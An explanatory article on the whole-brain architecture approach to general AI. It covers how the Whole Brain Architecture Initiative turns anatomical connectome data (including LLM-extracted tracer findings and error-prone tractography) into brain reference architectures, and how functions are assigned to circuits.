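# Whole-brain and brain-reference architectures: neuroanatomy as a design specification for general AI

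## What it means to use the brain as a design specification

Whole-brain architecture is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers treat the brain's regions and the connections between them as a plan that software must follow. The goal is artificial general intelligence (general AI). The Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an interview with the Japanese researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa, makes the usual contrast between a narrow system, which does one task such as searching the internet, driving a car, or playing a video game, and a general one, which would handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person. Large language models have since blurred that distinction. Yamakawa also gave a stricter criterion that remains more useful, which is that general AI solves problems nobody had in mind when designing it.

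The whole-brain architecture (WBA) approach is a programme for building general AI from the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit headed by Yamakawa. Engineers build a module for each part of the brain, usually with machine learning (methods that let software improve from data), and then connect the modules the way the parts are connected in the brain. Some researchers take more of their design from the brain than this, and many take much less.

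### Neurons, projections and maps

The brain consists of billions of neurons, which *Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as cells that exchange information through electrical and chemical signals. A neuron sends its signal along an axon, a thin fibre that ends on other neurons. At the contact point, called a synapse, the axon usually releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which acts on the receiving cell. When neurons in one part of the brain send a bundle of axons to another part, anatomists call the bundle a projection. Projections have a direction, so the hippocampus can project to a structure that does not project back.

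Anatomists also divide the brain into regions by position, cell type and connections. The regions discussed most in this literature are the neocortex, the folded outer sheet; the hippocampus, which matters for memory and navigation; the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that help select actions; and the amygdala, which plays a large part in fear. A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system. Some connectomes show single synapses, while others show only the links between whole regions.

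Anyone using the brain as a plan for software has to choose how much detail to include. In *The whole brain architecture approach*, the main statement of the method, Yamakawa (2021) argues that a plan listing only the big regions would not be enough to recreate what the brain does, while one that included the metabolism inside each neuron would be hard to design from and take a lot of computation to run. Yamakawa therefore chooses the mesoscopic level, which lies between whole regions and single cells. Its smallest unit is the uniform circuit, a group of neurons of one cell type in one region, which the method assumes carries one kind of signal.

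### Specifications and reference architectures

In software engineering, a specification is a document that sets out what a program must do before anyone writes it. It lists the program's parts and defines each part's interface, meaning what the part takes in and gives out. For example, the specification for an online shop might require a payment component that receives an amount and a card number and returns "accepted" or "refused". The programmer decides how the component reaches its answer, and another programmer can later replace the code without changing the rest of the shop.

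A reference architecture is a template for a family of similar systems. For example, a firm that builds many online shops might write one template specifying that every shop has a catalogue, a basket and a payment component, and how these connect. Each new project then starts from the template and fills in its own details.

The Initiative's version of this template is the brain reference architecture (BRA), a standard document with two parts. The brain information flow (BIF) maps the brain's wiring, and the hypothetical component diagram (HCD) gives a hypothesis about what each part of the brain computes. The University of Tokyo's 2021 press release on the standardised method, *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化*, describes the BRA as an "external design specification" for brain-like software. In Japanese software practice, external design covers what a system does from the outside and leaves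 its inner workings to a later stage.

People who specify an online shop know what they want it to do, but nobody wrote requirements for the brain. Anatomists can identify the parts and the connections between them, but somebody still has to propose what each part is for, which is why the diagram's name includes the word "hypothetical". In the standard illustration, a projection in the basal ganglia that releases the neurotransmitter dopamine becomes a link that carries a prediction error, which is roughly how much better or worse things turned out than expected. Anatomy shows that the projection exists, but the claim that it carries a prediction error is an interpretation, though a well-supported one.

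### Four degrees of reliance on the brain

Nearly everyone in AI can claim some debt to neuroscience, so the label "brain-inspired" does little to distinguish one system from another. It is more useful to ask what exactly engineers take from the brain, and what they would have to change if the neuroscience turned out to be wrong.

The lightest way to rely on the brain is to borrow a principle without copying the anatomy. The 2025 survey *Bridging Brains and Machines* traces reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to research on animal conditioning. It also links pruning, the removal of a network's least important connections, to the brain's loss of weak synapses during childhood and adolescence. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and colleagues made the general case for such borrowing in a 2017 review, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*.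 Yamakawa places DeepMind in this category, as a developer that refers to the brain at a fairly high level of abstraction. Reinforcement learning would still work if neuroscientists revised their account of conditioning.

Developers did not design the leading AI systems of December 2026 from neuroanatomy. Most of these systems use the transformer, whose attention mechanism is at most a borrowed idea. Taniguchi (2025) noted in *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots* that even among the large general-purpose models that control robots, very few refer to the whole brain.

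ACT-R and Soar are the best-known psychological architectures. Their builders start from theories of how people remember, decide and solve problems, and turn these into a fixed set of modules, such as a working memory and a store of if-then rules. They rely mostly on behavioural evidence, such as how long people take over a task and which mistakes they make. Researchers have since matched some ACT-R modules to brain regions, but a module is included because it explains behaviour. Yamakawa groups both systems with the tradition that grew out of symbolic AI, the programming of explicit rules and symbols. Yamakawa complains that projects in this tradition carry a large design burden because the researcher must work out the whole combination of mechanisms.

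In a **regional wiring specification**, the parts of the program correspond to parts of the brain, and the program may have a link only where the brain has one. The WBA approach is the most explicit case, but other groups use measured wiring too. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Damicelli and colleagues with reservoir computing, in which a network's internal connections stay fixed and only the layer that reads out the answer learns. The internal connections are normally random. Damicelli and colleagues replaced them with connections from macaque, marmoset and human brain data and measured performance on memory tasks. Later groups built the anatomy of the whole brain into networks that could also learn. The Initiative's method differs from these experiments because a BRA requires a stated function for each part before programming starts. In the experiments,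 nobody has to specify what each region does, and training may or may not determine it.

**Whole-brain emulation** aims to copy the brain's physical process. The reasoning is that if a computer simulates the neurons and their interactions closely enough, the simulation will do whatever the brain does. Brain simulation was among the central aims of Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, two academic projects in Lausanne. A survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) counted both among the four largest general-AI projects in the world, alongside DeepMind and OpenAI.

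Yamakawa uses the term "whole-brain simulation" and accepts its logic. The brain is a natural object, so it is reasonable to simulate it and judge the simulation by how well it reproduces the physical process. But researchers cannot yet observe the activity of a whole brain at sufficient resolution in space and time, and even with a complete recording, they would still have to work out how intertwined biological processes implement a function.

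Emulation therefore differs from the WBA approach in more than detail. An emulation could succeed without anyone understanding it, whereas the designers of a whole-brain architecture have to write down what each component does, and any wrong guess becomes part of the software. But the programmer may use any algorithm that fits the interface, however unlike a neuron it is. People seem to have confused the two approaches from the start. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2015), from the BICA 2015 conference on biologically inspired AI, includes a programme that lists a panel discussion titled "Is WBA whole brain simulation?"

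Some projects are near the border. Nengo, which Yamakawa mentions, models the brain's cognitive functions with simulated neurons that fire in pulses, but it does not explicitly aim at general AI. The Initiative's own researchers have also moved a little towards biology. In *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)*, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) let the developer choose, for each uniform circuit, between a model with pulsing neurons and a more abstract neural network that needs less computation.

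### The design-space argument

Yamakawa's case for the approach begins with the claim that the space of possible designs for a general system is too large to explore by trial and error. Engineers already have many mechanisms they could combine, but no single theory for choosing among them or connecting them.

Yamakawa gives no figure for the size of the design space, but a toy calculation shows the scale. Suppose a system has ten modules, and any module may or may not send a signal to any other. That makes 90 possible one-way links and 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, possible wiring diagrams. If each module could also do any one of five jobs, there would be 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, ways to assign the jobs for each diagram. Blind search through such a space is hopeless, but engineers do not search blindly. Yamakawa allows that a computer might explore the space mechanically, adding only that the necessary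 computing power was hard to secure "for the time being". He was writing in 2021, so the premise depends on the computing power available then. One objection to this premise is that mainstream developers have reached broad capability without consulting neuroanatomy.

The brain is also a working example of general intelligence. Restricting the search to brain-like designs is useful only if some good design remains, and the brain shows that at least one does. Strictly, though, it shows only that a complete biological brain works in a body. Two later objections concern the gap between that brain and the design specification. The first is that the wiring map doesn't match the brain of any actual animal. Yamakawa concedes that the map is "chimeric", with human data mainly for the neocortex and much of the rest from other primates and rodents. The second is that intelligence may depend on something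 the mesoscopic level leaves out. Taniguchi, who works within the WBA approach, raises a version of this objection by asking whether human-like intelligence also requires a human-like body.

From these two claims Yamakawa infers that staying close to the brain shrinks the search. In the toy calculation, fixing the wiring from anatomy reduces the 10²⁷ diagrams to one but leaves ten million ways to assign the jobs. The objection from underdetermination applies to these remaining assignments, because the same wiring may be compatible with several different designs. The objection that a brain-like system need not be a capable one also applies to Yamakawa's inference, since a small region of the design space can still contain many failures. Closeness to the brain also has to be measurable. Yamakawa worries that software will drift away from the brain during development, and proposes checking both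 adequacy (how well a BRA agrees with neuroscience) and fidelity (how well the software agrees with the BRA). Doubts about whether those checks can detect a wrong design also belong to this step.

The last premise is about people. The University of Tokyo's account lists three difficulties that became clear only after some years of work. Few people know both neuroscience and software development, and they are hard to train. There are too many relevant findings for any one person to turn into a design for the whole brain. Somebody also has to choose the right level of detail. Yamakawa responds by dividing the labour. One group reads the anatomical literature and writes the BRA, and another builds software from it, treating the component diagram as a list of requirements. Programmers can then take part without having studied neuroanatomy. The shared map should also help with integration, because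 when two teams have separately built a component for the same brain region, they can use the map to see which pieces to merge.

Yamakawa acknowledges that most users of a BRA will be unable to judge whether it is trustworthy, and so wants experts to inspect each one before it enters the shared database. The database will also hold contradictory hypotheses, provided each passes inspection. Underdetermination is therefore a problem here too, because a programmer who relies on the specification because they don't know neuroscience is poorly placed to choose between two specifications for the same circuit.

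None of these four premises concerns safety. In the 2017 interview, Yamakawa made the separate claim that an AI that follows the brain's architecture would be safer, because it should be easier to give human-like behaviour and values, and easier to communicate with even if it becomes more intelligent than people. Someone could accept the argument about search and reject this one, or the reverse.

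### The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

Yamakawa dates the basic idea to around 2014 and the Initiative's advocacy of it to 2015. In *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative*, Arakawa and Yamakawa (2016) write that the non-profit was founded in August 2015. By November the Initiative had its own session at the BICA conference, where the winners of its first hackathon presented a model of how the hippocampus develops place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot.

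At the time of the 2017 interview, Yamakawa also directed an AI laboratory at the Japanese company Dwango. The Initiative's stated mission was to develop human-friendly general AI openly, as a public good, and people involved guessed, on average, that human-level AI would arrive in 2030. According to the University of Tokyo, the Initiative lacked a clear method in those years for getting from neuroscience to software. The 2021 paper supplied one, but building with it has been slower. In May 2025, Yamakawa and colleagues wrote that the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems" and offered their new framework for construction and testing as a remedy.

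The Initiative was still active in 2026, on a modest scale. In April, Yamakawa (2026), in *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, invited nominations for its annual 50,000-yen prize. The 2025 recipients show how broadly the Initiative defines its field. Meysam Hashemi works on computer models of individual patients' brains, and Aran Nayebi studies natural intelligence with simulated agents that have bodies. Yamakawa scheduled the ceremony for the 11th Whole Brain Architecture Symposium, to be held that summer or autumn.

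The case for the approach may also be shifting. JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol.41 No.2 (Mar. 2026)* (2026), an issue of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's journal, carries an article by Yamakawa and Tawatsuji on the "enduring value" of brain-like general AI "in the Era of Universal Intelligence". In 2021, Yamakawa had presented the brain as a way to reach general AI sooner. The new title makes more sense if general AI arrives by another route and brain-like AI needs its own justification. Neuroscientists face related questions. CiNet (2026), a research centre in Osaka, asked on the programme of its October conference whether neuroscience can lead to better AI and whether neuroscientists should keep using AI models that stray from biology.

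## How anatomical findings are turned into a wiring map

Work on a brain reference architecture starts with its anatomical half, the brain information flow (BIF). A BIF is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a "circuit", which can be anything from the whole visual cortex to one small group of cells. Each arrow is a "connection", the BIF's name for a projection. The graph isn't specific to any task, so the same one should serve models of both eye movements and navigation. Designers assign functions afterwards, in the hypothetical component diagram, though in practice their hypotheses also affect what they include in the BIF.

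### The uniform circuit

Besides the problems of too much or too little detail, Yamakawa gives a reason from software for choosing the mesoscopic level. Components of a program pass arguments to one another, such as the amount and the card number that an online shop passes to its payment component. Both components have to treat each argument as the same kind of data, or the payment fails. A brain-based design therefore needs something in the brain that can serve as an argument. Yamakawa chooses populations of similar neurons because a receiving neuron can biochemically identify the type of neuron whose axon touches it, whereas signals from a whole region would mix many types.

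The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) splits the definition of a uniform circuit into an anatomical assumption, that a cell type within a region forms a unit, and a semantic assumption, that all the neurons in the unit encode the same kind of information. Neurons in a unit can fire at different times. Different place cells, for example, fire at different locations, but a programmer can treat the whole population as one vector (a list of numbers) that represents the animal's position.

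The evidence for the assumption about meaning is fairly limited. Yamakawa points to well-studied regions where a variable in a computational model matches one uniform circuit, but describes these only as "some known examples". The pattern may not hold across the whole brain, because neurons of one type might carry different kinds of signal at different moments, or cells at one end of a region might do a different job from cells at the other.

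Contributors can handle differences between positions within a region by dividing it further. The *BRA Data Preparation Manual* (Yamakawa, 2022) gives the example of CA1, a part of the hippocampus, split into distal and proximal halves. A 2024 dataset on the University of Tokyo's publication list divides distal CA1 again, lengthwise. These divisions may well be right, but they show that contributors cannot simply take the uniform circuits from an atlas.

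The method is also partly circular, because the functional hypothesis helps shape the anatomy that is supposed to constrain it. Yamakawa wants each uniform circuit to have its own output meaning, and tells contributors to merge circuits whose outputs mean the same thing. If a hypothesis requires a signal that no circuit in the database supplies, the contributor adds a new circuit. Contributors mark any circuit or link introduced only as a hypothesis as "makeshift", so that anyone who wants the observed anatomy alone can filter it out.

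### What a record contains

Contributors enter the data in a spreadsheet, with one sheet for circuits and another for connections. The table below shows an invented record for the dopamine neurons of the substantia nigra pars compacta (SNc), a small midbrain structure that Yamakawa treats as a uniform circuit.

| Field | What the contributor enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit identifier | A unique label, preferably from a standard atlas | SNc |
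| Sub-circuits | Any smaller circuits inside it | None |
| Transmitter | The chemical its neurons release | Dopamine |
| Action | Excitatory, inhibitory or modulatory | Modulatory |
| Cell count | Number of neurons, with species and source | 10,000 (mouse) |
| Projections | The circuits its axons reach | Striatum |
| Axon number | The size of each projection | 8,000 |
| Supporting reference | A paper, and the sentence or figure in it that shows the projection | Author, year, quotation |

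The sub-circuits field lets circuits nest and overlap. For example, the primary visual cortex lies inside the visual cortex, and a loop through the neocortex and the basal ganglia overlaps both. An arrow can end at a circuit of any size, but it must start at a uniform circuit, because an arrow from a mixed population would have no single meaning.

The entries for transmitter and action help the designers guess at function later. Excitatory neurons make their targets more likely to fire, inhibitory neurons make them less likely to fire, and modulatory neurons change how they respond to other inputs. For connections within the neocortex, the designers also want to know whether the link runs up the processing hierarchy from the senses (feedforward) or down it (feedback).

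The Initiative gives two reasons for counting cells and axons. Programmers can use the counts to decide how large to make each part of a neural network. The counts also put an upper limit on how much information a link can carry. If only a hundred axons join two circuits, for instance, the link probably doesn't carry a detailed picture.

The cited paper often doesn't match the link the designer needs. For example, a paper may report that the hippocampus projects to some region X, when the designer wants an arrow from CA1 to X. Yamakawa allows the entry, but the contributor must add a "<" sign to show that CA1 is only part of the circuit described in the paper. Such a paper is weak evidence for the link because the axons might all come from another part of the hippocampus.

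The spreadsheet calculates a credibility rating between 0 and 1 for every connection by combining scores for how well the regions match at each end, the journal, the type of article, the species, and the measurement method. Another rating combines all the records of the same projection, and reviewers can also enter their own ratings. The method and species scores bear directly on whether the connection exists in a human brain. The journal score does so much less directly, because good journals also publish mistakes.

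### Estimating the number of axons

Nobody has counted the axons in most projections, so Yamakawa estimates them for the mouse from two public resources. The Blue Brain Cell Atlas gives the number of neurons in each region. The Allen Mouse Brain Connectivity Atlas makes it possible to estimate a projection ratio, which is roughly the share of a region's output that goes to a particular target. The estimate is then:

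number of axons ≈ projection ratio × number of neurons

If a region has 200,000 neurons and 5% of its output goes to the target, the projection contains about 0.05 × 200,000 = 10,000 axons.

This figure is rough. The connectivity atlas measures how much labelled axon turns up in the target, so one axon that branches heavily there can look like several. Many neurons never send an axon out of their own region, and if a fifth of the 200,000 are local cells, the estimate falls to 8,000. A neuron that sends branches to several regions should count in full toward each projection, but the formula divides it among them. The errors also multiply. If the ratio could be wrong by half in either direction and the neuron count by a fifth, the original 10,000 could be anything from 4,000 to 18,000. That may still be accurate enough to decide whether a software component needs a hundred units or ten thousand.

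In 2021, Yamakawa could find no comprehensive neuron counts for the human brain, so even this rough calculation could not be done for the programme's main target.

### A human brain supplemented with other mammals

The best data on connections come from tracer studies. Researchers inject a dye or a virus into one region of a living animal's brain and wait for it to travel along the axons. They then kill the animal, slice the brain and see where the tracer ended up. The Allen Institute did this systematically for the mouse. Researchers can't do this to people, so human data come mainly from scans of living brains and from postmortem dissection and microscopy.

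The Initiative combines these sources under one set of names, taken from the Allen Developing Human Brain Atlas, which arranges 3,316 entries in a hierarchy of regions and sub-regions. For the human neocortex, Yamakawa also uses the Multilevel Human Brain Atlas, which includes the direction of links in the processing hierarchy and comes from EBRAINS, a European platform for brain data. Transmitter data were less complete. In 2021, Yamakawa knew of a brain-wide survey for fruit flies but none for any mammal. Yamakawa didn't consider this a major problem, because anatomists had studied the transmitters of the neocortex, hippocampus, basal ganglia and cerebellum in detail. Other subcortical regions, Yamakawa acknowledged, might need more data.

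The result is the composite that Yamakawa had called chimeric. The Initiative has since formally named it the "supplemented human connectome with other mammals", or SHCOM. It now relies mainly on rodent data for everything below the neocortex. The Initiative describes SHCOM as a hypothesis about human anatomy, and plans to rename its whole-brain database from WholeBIF to WholeSHCOM. The new name is less misleading, because a programmer could easily assume that a database of "the brain" describes a brain somebody has examined.

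### Extracting connections with language models

At first, an expert read the papers and typed the findings into a spreadsheet. *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* (Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa, 2024) sets out a plan for automating this work so that it could cover the whole brain. In 2023, the same group had presented a database that used prompts to a dialogue model to find descriptions of projections.

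Ashihara's grant report to Nihon University, *脳型 AI の基盤となる神経科学文献からの解剖学的知識の自動抽出* (芦原, 2025), describes software that extracts anatomical connections from neuroscience papers. The software fetches a paper, analyses its paragraphs, and converts the different names used for the same brain region to a standard one. A GPT-type language model then extracts the connections, and the software registers them in the WholeBIF database. Each extracted statement gets a credibility score based on factors including its anatomical resolution, the journal's ranking, and whether other papers cite the finding approvingly. Ashihara ran the system on about 20,000 papers and wants to extend it to 150,000.

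After feedback from 12 specialists, the system found 82% of the important connections and made 45% fewer false extractions. The first figure is encouraging, but the report doesn't give the share of extracted connections that are correct, which a designer would need most. The 45% reduction can't supply it without the original number of false extractions. For example, if the papers contain 1,000 important connections, the system finds 820. If an earlier version also produced 200 false ones, 110 remain and the database is mostly right, but if it produced 2,000, then 1,100 remain and most entries are wrong. The software also has trouble with poorly scanned text and with information that appears only in figures, which limits its use on older papers, where a good deal of classical anatomy is recorded this way.

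*Connectomics Informed by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pipeline that asks a language model about every possible pair of brain regions, without giving it any papers to read, and uses the answers as prior expectations when reconstructing connections from brain scans. This is convenient, since the model has presumably absorbed a lot of anatomy in training. But agreement between the resulting reconstruction and the published literature proves little, because the model's expectations came from that literature.

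### False connections in human imaging

Even a perfect extraction system would copy the errors in the papers. The main way to see connections in a living person is diffusion MRI, which measures the directions in which water moves most easily through each small cube of tissue. Water moves more easily along axons than across them, so software can join these directions into long lines, called streamlines, that should follow the axon bundles. This method, called tractography, can go wrong where bundles meet, because bundles that cross and bundles that touch and then bend apart can produce nearly the same pattern of directions.

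In *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography* (2017), Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues measured how often tractography goes wrong. They built a simulated human brain from 25 major bundles that a radiologist had identified in a high-quality scan, then generated the images a scanner would produce from it. Twenty research groups tried to recover the bundles from these images and submitted 96 reconstructions. On average, a reconstruction contained 21 of the 25 real bundles and 88 that didn't exist. Because 41 of the false bundles appeared in most of the reconstructions, laboratories that independently report the same connection from tractography may all be making the same mistake.

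Better scanners alone would not stop tractography programs from producing false fibre bundles. When Maier-Hein and colleagues gave these programs exact, noise-free fibre directions, the programs still produced about 100 false bundles.

In *Validate your white matter tractography algorithms*, Renauld, Théberge and colleagues (2023) rescored all 96 reconstructions and found faults in the original test, including broken or looping streamlines in the supposedly correct answer. They also note that the number of false bundles depends heavily on how one groups stray streamlines, and they no longer use it as a score. Their results still support the general conclusion, since on average only 52.5% of the streamlines belonged to real bundles. That percentage is safer to quote than the count of 88 false bundles.

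Tractography looks better in comparisons with real animals. In the macaque, researchers can check it against tracers, and *Imaging the structural connectome with hybrid MRI-microscopy tractography* describes the dataset that several groups use, with injections into 29 of 91 cortical areas across 28 monkeys. *Microscopy-informed structural connectivity mapping in the in vivo human brain* found in 2026 that a conventional method scored an area under the curve of 0.911 against tracer data of this kind. This means that the method would rank a randomly chosen pair of connected areas above a randomly chosen unconnected pair about 91% of the time. A new method based on a neural network scored almost the same, at 0.916.

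Both methods were worse at estimating how strong a connection is. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the tracer measurements, so the scans accounted for a little over a third of the variation in strength. *Tractography passes the test* cites a similar figure, 0.59, from an earlier monkey study in its introduction. A BIF designer can therefore trust a scan more as evidence that two cortical areas are linked than as a source for the axon-number field.

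Errors also cluster in particular places. *Mapping short association fibre connectivity up to V3 in the human brain* cites a macaque study that found no false connections along paths of up to 20 mm, but more as paths grew longer. Another competition with macaque data, reviewed in *Mesoscale Brain Mapping*, showed that programs commonly fail where bundles branch, fan out or turn. This is a problem for a whole-brain design because the architecture depends on links between distant regions.

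If the map omits a link that the brain uses, a programmer who follows it faithfully may be unable to make the system work. False links do less obvious harm, but each one lets the programmer include a connection that the brain lacks, which weakens the constraint that anatomy was meant to impose on the design. Researchers can't easily correct either kind of error in humans because, according to *Millennium Pathways for Tractography* (2025), the field still has no widely accepted ground truth for structural connections.

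### What differences between species do to the composite

Tracer data from animals avoid most of these problems, but the human brain may not have the same wiring. *Cross-species neuroanatomy in primates using tractography* gives the neocortex as 28% of the brain in rats, 72% in macaques and 80% in humans. These figures support the Initiative's decision to base the neocortex on primates. They are weaker evidence on whether rodents are a good guide to subcortical regions, since a region that serves a much larger neocortex may also have different inputs.

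Macaques are also an imperfect substitute for humans, even in the visual system, which anatomists know unusually well. *Connectional differences between humans and macaques in the MT+ complex* describes differences in the wiring of a group of areas involved in seeing motion. These areas belong to the part of the composite map where the two species are supposed to match most closely.

*Cross-species Standardised Cortico-Subcortical Tractography*, however, finds similar patterns in the bundles between the cortex and deeper structures in 6 macaques and 50 humans. A composite has to get these links right. But the researchers designed their search rules for the macaque, with tracer studies as a guide, and then transferred them to the human scans. This is a sensible way to find shared bundles, but it would tend to miss a bundle that only humans have. At a 2024 meeting, specialists debated whether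 animal brains are a useful guide to human anatomy. The published summary by Roebroeck, Haber and colleagues (2025) is titled *Animal models are useful in studying human neuroanatomy with tractography*, but it acknowledges anatomical and biological differences between species.

The composite is most vulnerable where a region described from one species connects to a region described from another. If a human cortical area has 100 million neurons and a designer applies a projection ratio of 5% borrowed from the mouse, the formula gives 5 million axons. They arrive at a structure that might contain only 1 million cells in the mouse, which is a connection no animal has. (These numbers are again invented.) Because contributors record the species next to each cell count and each connection, a designer can spot the mismatch and rescale, but the scaling factor is another guess. The assembled graph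 might not work as a brain even if every entry were correct for the animal it came from.

### Synapse-level maps

The most detailed connectomes come from electron microscopy. Researchers cut preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them, and use AI to trace each neuron from slice to slice before people correct the result. In 2025, the MICrONS project published such a map for about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, a volume several hundred times smaller than the whole mouse brain. The researchers had also recorded the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse was alive, so it is possible to compare what a cell does with what it connects to and directly test, in that patch of cortex, whether cells of one type carry one kind of signal.

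Complete maps of a nervous system at this resolution come from insects. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Cell*, 2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* puts the total at more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. In June 2026, Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* covered another complete map of a fly's brain and nerve cord.

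The fly data help in judging the mesoscopic approach, because researchers can calculate from them the kind of wiring map that the Initiative has to piece together from papers. An earlier version of the work, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), sorted 166,691 neurons into 11,691 types, or about 14 neurons per type. Researchers can group the neurons by type and region and add up the synapses between the groups to get something very like a BIF, with measured connections and no makeshift entries. They could then test how much information the grouping loses, for example by checking whether neurons of the same type share the same targets. The wiring still leaves out much about how the neurons behave, which anyone simulating the fly has to supply.

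None of this amounts to a synapse-level map of a human brain. Electron microscopy requires dead, sliced tissue, and reconstructing the wiring from the images takes an enormous amount of work. The MRC LMB, a British laboratory that took part in the male fly project, estimates in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* that the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 500,000 times as many. At the same rate per neuron, mapping one human brain would take more than 20 million years of labour, and human neurons are much larger and harder to trace. Automation should reduce this a great deal. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (Celii, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes software for the correction stage, where much of the human effort goes. But even a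 thousandfold saving would leave more than 20,000 years of work.

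## How functions are assigned to the wiring

Contributors use structure-constrained interface decomposition (SCID) to get from the wiring map to the hypothetical component diagram (HCD). SCID splits a brain region's overall function into components that fit its known wiring. Software designers also break large functions into smaller ones, but SCID requires each component to correspond to a circuit in the brain information flow (BIF), and each link between components to a projection.

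Neuroscientists usually work out what a circuit does by recording its activity and finding something outside the brain that the activity varies with, as the activity of place cells varies with an animal's location. Yamakawa argues that this succeeds mainly near the senses and muscles, or where the activity has an obvious counterpart such as a reward. Elsewhere, neurons mix so many kinds of information that no simple correlation appears. Anatomists have wiring data for almost the whole brain, so a method based on wiring could cover circuits that recordings leave unexplained.

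A designer using SCID has to assume that brain regions have purposes, and that these purposes can be broken down into parts like those of a machine. Yamakawa defends this by arguing that the brain evolved under natural selection, so its mechanisms often serve some purpose. This is reasonable, but some circuits may be by-products of something else, and the designer will probably assign those a function too.

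### From a region to a list of candidates

Contributors first build the BIF for a region of interest (ROI), the part of the brain they want to model. They then choose the region's top-level function (TLF), the overall job they assume it does. The region and the function depend on each other because the function has to turn the signals that enter the region into the signals that leave it. If a contributor moves the region's boundary, the inputs and outputs change, and the function may have to change too. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021), which proposes a brain-based design for robots, notes that designers often go back and forth between the BIF and the function. They also sketch a provisional component diagram to check that at least one mechanism could perform the function.

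The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative recommends a fairly wide region, because a small one with simple wiring is compatible with too many functions. As a toy example, suppose that each circuit could plausibly do any of five jobs, and that for each link there is a one-in-five chance that the receiver can use the sender's output. A single circuit leaves five hypotheses. Three circuits have 5³ = 125 combinations of jobs, and if three links join them, about 125 × (1/5)³ = 1 combination remains. With only two links, about five remain, as many as for the single circuit. So a wider region helps only if it adds more links than circuits.

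Contributors next list candidate component diagrams. For each component, they record the matching circuit, a label, where its output goes, and how it produces that output from its inputs. They also record the "output semantics", or what the signal means to the rest of the system, such as "estimated current position".

Finally, contributors reject candidates that conflict with neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development. For example, many modellers have proposed that place cells get their responses by combining signals from grid cells, which fire at many regularly spaced spots as an animal moves around. But Fukawa, Aizawa and colleagues (2020) note in *Identifying Core Regions for Path Integration on Medial Entorhinal Cortex* that young rodents have working place cells about two and a half weeks after birth, while grid cells appear only at four weeks. Contributors should therefore reject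 a diagram in which place cells get their information solely from grid cells, or at least limit it to adults.

The Initiative would like one diagram to survive, but cares more that the initial list is complete. Under the guide, the listing step is unfinished if only one candidate remains because the contributor thought of only a few. Keeping several is also practical, because somebody will eventually have to join the design to one for a neighbouring region, and a diagram that looked best in isolation may not fit.

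### Requirements and capabilities

Designers can derive a function from a requirement or a capability. A requirement is something the whole system needs a part to do, such as choose between two actions. A capability is something a circuit can do because of how it is built, whatever system it belongs to. People easily confuse the two because a phrase such as "selects actions" could describe either.

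The Initiative's example is reciprocal inhibition, in which two groups of inhibitory neurons suppress each other. In a simple model, each group's output moves gradually towards its own input minus twice the other group's output, and cannot fall below zero. If the inputs are 1.0 and 0.8 and both groups start silent, the group with the stronger input gets slightly ahead, suppresses the other more than it is suppressed, and settles at 1.0 while the other falls to 0. The circuit turns a small difference in input into a clear choice, and would do so anywhere in the brain or in neurons grown in a dish.

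This capability could meet the requirement to choose an action, but the designer still has to show that the two inputs come from circuits whose signals represent the strength of the case for each action, and that the circuits receiving the output use it as a decision. A designer could also use the same motif to remember an earlier choice. If the two inputs in the example now swap, the group that won stays active at 0.8 because it is still suppressing the other. A system that has to choose actions could also use a different circuit to do so.

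Contributors separate the two kinds of function in a function realization graph (FRG), which shows how higher functions depend on lower ones. They place the top-level function at the top as a requirement and the components of the HCD at the bottom. Yamakawa's data manual gives each kind of node its own prefix, so "R.FearExtinctionControl" is a requirement and "C.MutualInhibition" is a capability. "A." marks an assembly of circuits, and "U." marks a uniform circuit.

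Contributors following the manual must also explain in writing how the lower requirements together fulfil a higher one, how the computation inside a component produces its capability, and how that capability supports the requirement. A language model then assesses the explanations. Separating capabilities from requirements lets a reader who finds "selects actions" in a design tell whether the circuit is known to be able to do this or the designer only needs it to.

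In 2025, Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues modelled the six-layer circuit that repeats across the neocortex, working both bottom up and top down, in the dataset *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference*. Working bottom up, they matched common wiring motifs to capabilities. For example, feedback inhibition lets the strongest signal win, while disinhibition, in which one inhibitory neuron silences another, acts as a gate. Working top down, they chose dynamic Bayesian inference as the circuit's function. This is a mathematical procedure for combining expectations with new evidence about a changing situation.

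Suppose a person hears rustling in a garden and expects a cat with probability 0.7 and a fox with probability 0.3. They then glimpse a tail, which they would see with probability 0.2 if the animal were a cat and 0.6 if it were a fox. Multiplying each expectation by the matching probability of seeing the tail gives 0.14 for the cat and 0.18 for the fox. Dividing each by their sum, 0.32, gives updated probabilities of about 0.44 and 0.56. In the design by Yamauchi and colleagues, layer 4 supplies the evidence from the senses, and one type of layer 5 neuron supplies the expectation. Inhibitory neurons help to multiply and rescale the numbers, and another type of layer 5 neuron carries the result.

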